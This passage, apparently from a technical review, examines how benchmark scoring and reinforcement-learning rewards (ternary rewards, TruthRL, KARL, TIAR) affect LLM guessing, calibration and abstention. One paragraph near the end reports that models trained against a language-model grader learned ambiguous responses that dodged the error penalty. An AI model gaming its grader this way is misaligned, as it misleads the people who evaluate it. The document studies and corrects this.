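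Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from the reasoning a model does while answering. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and changes of direction from R1-Distill's reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Non-reasoning models became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a binary reward.

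Zeng and colleagues tested the same two Qwen-based models, along with Skywork, on different questions. They asked for a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill (imitated reasoning) | Skywork (further reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.752 (10%) | 0.240 (66%) | 0.183 (51%) |
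| GPQA | 0.411 (39%) | 0.217 (63%) | 0.174 (64%) |
| LiveBench reasoning | 0.472 (43%) | 0.152 (73%) | 0.074 (85%) |
| FreshQA | 0.438 (35%) | 0.483 (36%) | 0.442 (36%) |
| SimpleQA | 0.623 (5%) | 0.702 (7%) | 0.624 (7%) |

R1-Distill was better calibrated than the ordinary model on the three reasoning tests but worse on the two factual ones, whereas Yoon and colleagues found it better on TriviaQA. The models are the same, so the disagreement must come from the questions or the prompts. Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern with three kinds of prompt, which suggests that the questions are the cause. R1-Distill gets 73% of TriviaQA right but only 7% of SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely states a confidence below 55%, so it can look well calibrated on the familiar trivia in TriviaQA but must be badly overconfident on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

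Part of the difference on factual questions also comes from abstention. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for the questions each model attempted, so the ordinary model's score excludes thousands of questions it was unlikely to get right. On the factual questions that both models attempted, the scores were closer, at 0.591 and 0.640.

Comparing R1-Distill with Skywork gives the most direct evidence here about reinforcement learning. ECE fell on all five tests. Better accuracy can't fully explain this, because accuracy fell by 14 points on AIME. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence on that test fell by about 20 points. This conflicts with the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured, but their model answered without extended reasoning, while Skywork could reconsider before stating its confidence.

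The benefit isn't consistent even for the same pair of models. Yoon and colleagues also tested Skywork and found that its ECE was slightly higher than R1-Distill's on TriviaQA (0.052 against 0.042) and on NonambigQA, another set of factual questions (0.219 against 0.195).

More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Because every answer was wrong, the rise in ECE was a rise in stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues averaged over right and wrong answers, so a model could improve on their measures while becoming more confident in its persistent errors.

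Models that get better at stating their confidence don't go back to declining questions, either. R1-Distill gave well-calibrated confidence on TriviaQA when the prompt asked for it, but it almost never declined a question on SimpleQA or FreshQA. A user who doesn't ask for a confidence estimate may therefore see less doubt from the model that is better at estimating its own uncertainty.

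## Benchmarks that reward guessing and tests that state the penalty

A benchmark can encourage guessing even if no model trains on its questions. Developers try many versions of a model, with different data and training methods, and use benchmark scores to decide which ones to keep. Suppose one version gets 50% of the questions right and 45% wrong, while another gets 47% right and 20% wrong and declines to answer the rest. The first version has higher accuracy, so the next round of development starts from the model that guesses more. Over many rounds, these choices favor guessing, as a binary reward does.

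Benchmark scores also affect which research ideas developers adopt. A method that makes a model abstain when it is unsure usually lowers its accuracy, because some of the withheld guesses would have been right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from using such methods, which helps explain why models still hallucinate even though researchers have found many ways to reduce the problem.

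### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine tests created by others, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single test of their own.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
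|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice science | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Writing that must follow precise instructions | HELM and Open LLM | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks, many of them reasoning puzzles | Open LLM | None |
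| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | Its own | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Its own | None |

Even WildBench, the only exception, can favour guessing. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10. The grading instructions are to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore earn a few points, but fewer than a useful-looking answer that contains an invented fact.

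Language models also grade many of the other benchmarks, for example by deciding whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long, wrong solutions as correct, even in mathematics. Such mistakes raise the expected score for a detailed guess further above the score for abstaining.

The ten benchmarks probably don't all encourage guessing equally. An IFEval task might ask for a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and "I don't know" is rarely a sensible response to that kind of request. The incentive to guess matters more on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, where a model often can't answer the question but gets full credit for a lucky guess.

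Some tests do reward a model for saying it doesn't know. HELM's separate safety leaderboard includes BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Researchers have also built benchmarks for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of these will not be enough, because a model that abstains more may do better on one of them but worse on hundreds of accuracy tests. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

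### The cost of caution on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. Earlier figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 showed the same pattern. In those, o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%, compared with 22% and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an added instruction, which told the models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should always make their best guess. These are percentages of all 4,326 questions:

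| Model | Instruction about scoring | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. It had scored lower on the ordinary test because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge.

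With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but gained only about 6 correct answers, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. When it could choose whether to answer, 43% of its answers were right. GPT-5-mini was therefore fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, though most of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the question

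An instruction like this is a simple open rubric, the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. To find out whether open rubrics would change a developer's decisions, they tested a method for reducing hallucinations on four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method, a consistency check, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
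2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer becomes the final one. Otherwise, the final response is an abstention.

They ran all the SimpleQA questions with and without the check. One version of the prompt did not mention scoring, and the others offered 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Results were similar in a small test where the prompt stated the penalties instead of the credit.

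When the prompt offered no credit for abstaining, the model instead used the third step to pick the better of its two answers, since abstaining could only lose points.

The table gives average scores without and then with the check:

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
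| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which the check reduced from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

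When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. The second column shows that the check also raised scores under a one-point penalty that the models didn't know about. Deducting points for errors is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile, even if the prompt doesn't mention the deduction.

Stating the scoring rule also lets a model adjust its behaviour. GPT-5 without the check scored 0.18 when it was told about the one-point penalty and 0.05 when it wasn't. Stating the rule makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge too. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 in the ordinary test, largely because it abstained more often, but the gap fell to 4 points when the instructions made clear that both models should always guess.

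The gains in the third column should be read more cautiously because they come from choosing between two answers, while the losses in the first column come from abstaining when two answers disagree. The experiment shows that a system that knows the rule can use its second answer to decide whether to abstain when errors are penalized, and to make a better guess when they aren't. It doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy. The check also requires three responses from the model instead of one, which the scores don't account for.

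All four models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 75% would have stayed above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for the ability to abstain whenever confidence falls below a given target. By this standard, the four models were overconfident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also reports that models answer too often when the stated penalty is high.

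The same approach can convert other existing benchmarks. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts for testing 11 leading models on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, and the prompts include an instruction to maximise expected reward. On the two multiple-choice tests, "I don't know" becomes a fifth option. The penalty for a wrong answer goes up to 100 points. At that level, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Much smaller penalties can discourage blind guessing. With four possible answers, a random guess has an expected score of zero when the penalty is a third of a point.

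### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

A few prominent benchmarks already penalize wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which ranges from −100 to 100, with abstentions counting as zero. This is a one-point penalty for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

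In November 2025, most of the 40 models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and only four had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because of its high accuracy, and Claude 4.1 Opus followed with 4.8. Anthropic had led shortly before Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking, which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to a low hallucination rate. It attributed the high positions of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy.

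Scores rose sharply over the next year. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The actual progress is probably greater than the rise in scores, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on net score. The published figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, and that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The two models would tie with a penalty of roughly half a point per error, so which one ranks higher depends on the scoring rule, as it does for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

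Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. But its net score was at most 46, so it must have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about half. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still leave many questions unanswered, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

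The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Of every 32 questions Fable 5.1 doesn't answer correctly, it answers 22 wrongly, so its rate is about 69%. If it answered one of those 32 correctly instead of abstaining, the rate would rise to 22 in 31, or 71%, with no change in the number of errors. The rate is therefore a poor target unless accuracy also counts.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a version of its Intelligence Index, a leading general ranking of models, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. If the hallucination part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would gain from answering one more question only if it had at least a 58% chance of being right. The index thus discourages some guessing, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but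 most of it measures other abilities, such as coding and scientific work.

Artificial Analysis also adapted multiple-choice questions from an older benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, by adding an option to decline. The questions are part of its Decision Index, a separate ranking for models that make decisions about documents and other inputs. The option changes the incentive to guess only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

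Some developers report net scores themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. (Anthropic uses a scale from −1 to 1 and published the result before version 1.1 of the benchmark came out, so the number isn't comparable with those above.) The older Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error.

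Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 had similar net scores with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more wrong answers. The numbers of correct and wrong answers must therefore have risen by similar amounts. This makes Mythos 5.1 look better on accuracy, but it would look worse with a penalty of three points. Anthropic reports this result in its alignment assessment, not in the capabilities chapter, so a reader who compares models only by capability could miss it.

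### Objections to changing the scoring

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the model to be, and Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary benchmarks are more realistic in this respect. A model could follow every stated threshold in a test and still guess freely when a user asks a question without one. The experiments also show that models differ widely when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. To measure this default behaviour, a test has to leave the penalty out of the prompt, so developers have reason to use both kinds of test. Stated thresholds could also be useful outside tests. For example, a company that builds a medical product on a model could include one in its instructions to the model.

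Choosing the penalty is also difficult. Kalai and colleagues agree that no single value suits every situation, and they regard the one-point penalty in net scores as only arguably better than none. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how far apart they are. Testing each model at several stated penalties avoids having to pick one, but it produces several rankings, which makes a leaderboard harder to read. Test writers could instead give each question a hidden penalty that matches the harm an error would do. This would test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but the writers would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

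Scoring each response as correct, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for hedged answers. "I would guess Lima" may be more useful than either "Lima" or "I don't know", but a grader has to put it in one of the three. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme deliberately simple and say it would be desirable for benchmarks to handle hedged language as well. Until they do, a model that did well on penalized tests might learn to abstain where a hedged answer would have helped.

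A more basic objection is that leaderboards may not cause hallucination at all. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't cause it directly, but argue that accuracy rankings motivate developers to build models that guess. Their experiment supports part of this argument, because the consistency check reduced accuracy in all four models. But the experiment didn't involve training a model or observing how developers choose between methods.

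Recent models give mixed evidence on whether benchmarks affect how often models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so companies don't choose what to release solely by accuracy on one benchmark. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early chatbots, even while most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. On the other hand, Google's models changed a lot in the year after AA-Omniscience appeared. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every SimpleQA question, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience a year later. Google may have responded to the new benchmark, but it could equally have found better training methods or listened to its customers. A direct test would give two teams the same base model, have one choose between versions by accuracy and the other by net score, and compare how often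 the final models guess.

Developers may also worry that people will stop using a model that often says "I don't know". The consistency check made Grok 4 decline about half of the SimpleQA questions, up from about 4%. Across the four models, between a fifth and a third of the withheld answers were correct. Someone who can easily verify an answer might prefer to see it. The preference data described earlier also suggest that raters slightly disfavour even hedged answers.

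But penalizing errors does not require a model to be this cautious. Always abstaining earns a net score of zero, well below the leading models, and a test that includes a penalty of zero shows when a model won't guess but should. Tests of obscure facts also exaggerate how often a model would have to decline ordinary requests. A developer could set a low confidence threshold for trivia and a high one for drug doses, but this works only if the model follows the threshold. Four leading models did not follow it reliably when only the prompt told them to, as their negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show.

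## Rewards that penalise wrong answers and spare abstentions

If a model doesn't reliably follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, developers can build one into its training reward. John Schulman proposed such a reward in his 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, available as Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. An unhedged correct answer would earn the most, followed by a hedged correct answer, an uninformative response, a hedged wrong answer and finally an unhedged wrong answer.

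Suppose these five responses earn 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3 points. If the answer has probability p of being correct, stating it plainly has an expected reward of 4p − 3, and hedging it has an expected reward of 1.5p − 1. The model does best by abstaining when p is below 67%, hedging when it is between 67% and 80%, and answering plainly when it is above 80%. If hedging instead halved both the gain and the loss, a hedged answer would always have half the expected reward of a plain one, so hedging would never be the best choice.

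Goldberg, writing about the talk, suggested a simpler scale with very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstentions and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that the right scores would be hard to find and that a model might learn to say "I don't know" too often. Most later experiments have used three levels like these, and their main problem has been models abstaining too often.

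### How three levels change the incentive

The standard ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With this one-point error penalty, the correctness threshold is 0.5. Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a and the answer has probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a, or when p is above (1 + a)/2.

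GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question, applies this threshold through the group's mean reward. In a group of G responses with C correct and W wrong, the mean is (C − W)/G. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is

(W − C)/(Gσ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, or in other words when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

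| Correct, wrong, abstained | Correct response | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3 | 1.98 | 0.54 | −0.90 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

In the first group, a binary reward would discourage the three abstentions as much as the wrong answers. The ternary reward makes the abstentions more likely, but still favours the correct response most.

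### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues tested this reward in TruthRL, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They trained their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. The prompt told the models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger Llama model judged the answers.

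They compared the ternary reward with a binary one and several other methods. R-Tuning here means fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the label for any question the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. RFT uses the same labels but trains on the model's own reasoning. RLHF and RLKF are forms of preference training, and RLKF bases the preferences on what the model seems to know. These are average percentages over the four question sets, without access to documents:

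| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| RFT | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 62.5 | 15.7 |
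| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The Llama model trained with the ternary reward avoided about 30 errors for each correct answer it gave up compared with the untrained model, and 7.5 compared with the model trained on the binary reward. If a correct answer earns one point, the ternary version therefore scores higher than the binary one when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.13 points. For Qwen, accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary one, but the threshold is still only 0.17.

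The ternary reward reduced accuracy more when the researchers supplied documents with each question. Llama then got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong with the binary reward, compared with 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong with the ternary reward. The two would score the same if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost 0.27. Both rewards improved on the untrained model, which got 37.7% right and 54.1% wrong.

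The trained models did not always keep to the 50% threshold. On MuSiQue without documents, the hardest test, Llama got 8.2% of questions right and 16.0% wrong after ternary training, so it would have earned a higher training reward by declining every question. Before training, however, it had got 64.7% wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These are percentages for Llama on CRAG with documents:

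| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because it gives the highest net score (correct minus wrong answers). But that score deducts one point per wrong answer, so it favours the reward with the same threshold. If each wrong answer lost more than about 1.7 points, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining would score higher.

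The grader mattered more than the exact reward. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language model as grader during training, Llama ended up declining to answer about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. Such a strict check rejects many correct answers because their wording differs from the reference, so it presumably marked Llama wrong most of the time on almost every question.

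Another variant used the R-Tuning labels to decide when abstaining should earn a full point. This raised the binary reward's average net score with documents from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered the ternary reward's from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels, which they made once before training, go out of date as the model learns. DPO, which learns from pairs of responses prepared in advance, had a similar limitation. It left 51.1% of answers wrong, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Preparing new pairs after each round of DPO lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

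The benefit was smaller for models that made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average rate of wrong answers over the four tests fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. These models are much weaker than current leading ones, for which the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When a model declines everything

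When Gao and colleagues used the same ternary reward on NaturalQuestions, abstentions rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the smallest of the three they tried, the model soon abstained on every question.

To find the cause, the researchers sampled a group of eight responses to each question from the untrained models. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO favours abstaining equally strongly, however small the difference in reward between a wrong answer and an abstention.

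If six responses are wrong and earn −1, and two abstain and earn 0, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If abstaining earns −0.9 instead, the mean becomes −0.975, and an abstention is only 0.075 above it. But the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, to 0.0433, so the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

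Lowering the reward for abstaining does discourage abstention when the group contains a correct response as well as wrong ones. With one correct response, four wrong ones and three abstentions, changing the reward from 0 to −0.9 changes the advantage of abstaining from 0.54 to −0.29. This effect weakens as abstentions become more common. If seven responses abstain and one attempts an answer, the attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, for any abstention reward between −1 and 1. Training then favours attempting a question only if more than half of attempts succeed, although an abstention reward of −0.9 is meant to favour attempts whenever more than 5% succeed.

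When all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero. If this happens on every question, learning stops, and the model keeps abstaining even on questions it could have answered.

Abstaining on every question can also be the best policy for a model that can't tell which questions it knows. If such a model is right less than half the time, answering loses points on average, whereas abstaining earns zero. The untrained Llama model was below that threshold on NaturalQuestions, but training with the binary reward raised its accuracy above 50%. A model that stops answering early in training therefore misses the chance to become accurate enough for answering to earn points on average.

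The collapse is not inevitable. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Llama still answered about half of the questions, and with suitable settings Gao and colleagues also trained ternary models that answered some. The two groups used different training questions. Wei and colleagues also had the model reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues had it respond without step-by-step reasoning in at most 64 tokens. It is unclear which difference mattered most.

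### Tuning the reward for abstaining

The simplest repair is to try several abstention rewards and keep the one that works best. Jha and colleagues did this with two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The first row for each model gives its results before training:

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
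|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Before training | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| Granite | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 |
| Granite | −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| Granite | 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen | Before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
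| Qwen | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0, Granite went from hardly abstaining to declining 78% of the questions. Before training, 48% of its attempted answers were correct, which is above the threshold for −0.25 and below the one for 0. Qwen was right on 71% of its attempts, above every threshold in the table, and never stopped answering. Both models behaved roughly as if comparing their overall accuracy with the threshold, although some of their choices were more selective.

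The reward that works therefore depends on the model and the questions, and developers have to find it by repeating the training with different values. For Qwen, no setting clearly improved on the untrained model. With a reward of 0, it lost almost 10 points of accuracy and made about as many errors as before. With a reward of 0.3, its error rate and its accuracy both fell by about 17 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

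Granite almost never abstained on open questions in competition mathematics, so Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training questions. They then applied reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5. The resulting model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 39%. With reinforcement learning alone and an abstention reward of −0.25, the model answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly. The model that abstained therefore gave 31 fewer correct answers per hundred questions but only 8 fewer wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer lost almost four points for each point a correct answer earned. Much of the loss of correct answers probably came from the fine-tuning.

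### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to link the reward to what the model currently knows. KARL estimates this from the group of responses that GRPO already samples for each question. If at least one response in the group is correct, KARL treats the model as able to answer the question. A correct response then earns 1, while abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Unlike labels made before training, the estimate changes as the model learns.

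This reward still pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as before in the groups that cause the collapse. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, rewards of −1 and 1 again give advantages of −0.58 and 1.73. KARL therefore adds a first stage, in which half of the training questions use an ordinary binary reward. On those questions, a group with no correct response has no effect, so the model can become more accurate before abstentions dominate. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

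The table compares KARL with the standard ternary reward on NaturalQuestions, which the models trained on, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions they had not seen. KARL scores higher than the ternary reward when the penalty for errors is below the value in the last column, and lower when it is above.

| Model and test | Ternary: correct, wrong, declined (%) | KARL: correct, wrong, declined (%) | Penalty for a tie |
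|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NaturalQuestions | 34.9, 11.5, 53.6 | 42.7, 16.7, 40.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 39.0, 4.0, 57.0 | 57.7, 9.5, 32.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NaturalQuestions | 11.9, 5.1, 83.0 | 26.3, 24.2, 49.5 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BioASQ | 25.2, 7.0, 67.8 | 43.0, 21.8, 35.2 | 1.2 |

KARL gave more correct answers in every case, but also more wrong ones, partly because it encourages answering when the model is less likely to be right. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of its attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer, and in those groups KARL scores an abstention as low as an error. The ternary reward with a one-point penalty would favour abstaining on that question.

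Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score, and KARL scores higher than the ternary reward in all four of these cases. Their formula simplifies to the share of correct answers plus U(1 − U), where U is the share of questions declined. Replacing wrong answers with abstentions therefore raises the score until the model declines half of the questions, and lowers it after that. This counts heavily against the ternary Qwen model, which declined 83% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer instead, that model would score 6.8 and the KARL version 2.1.

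The first stage has to be balanced. When it used only the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining entirely and didn't resume in the second stage, ending with 44.5% of its answers wrong. Without the binary reward, accuracy fell to 36.0%. KARL also needs difficult training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it declined only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. When they used groups of four responses instead of eight, a group often contained no correct response even though the model could answer the question, and accuracy fell to 32.2%.

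Gao and colleagues also found that training encouraged ambiguous responses when a language model alone decided whether a response was correct, wrong or an abstention. The grader could count these responses as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so the model being trained avoided the penalty for errors. The researchers therefore first searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted any match as an abstention.

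That fix can deny credit to hedged answers, even when they are right. In one example, the ternary model wrote that a chicken population would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome, and the check counted this as an abstention. Schulman's scale, unlike a three-level reward, would allow partial credit for such an answer.

### Adjusting the advantage instead of the reward

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change how strongly training responds to abstentions. They first considered replacing the abstention reward of 0 with 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct attempts in the group, so that abstaining would earn more on harder questions. But raising this reward also raises the group's mean reward, which weakens the push towards the rare correct answers. In a test, this version lowered accuracy by 0.76 points and hardly changed how well the model abstained.

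TIAR avoids this by keeping the ternary reward, calculating advantages as usual, and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of abstentions only. In the group with one correct response, four wrong ones and three abstentions, p̂ is 0.2, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.54 to 1.14. In a group with four correct responses and one wrong one, the advantage of abstaining falls from −0.54 to −1.14.

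The adjustment always has the same sign as the original advantage, so TIAR strengthens the push on both sides of the 50% threshold without moving the threshold. It also doesn't prevent collapse, since with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73.

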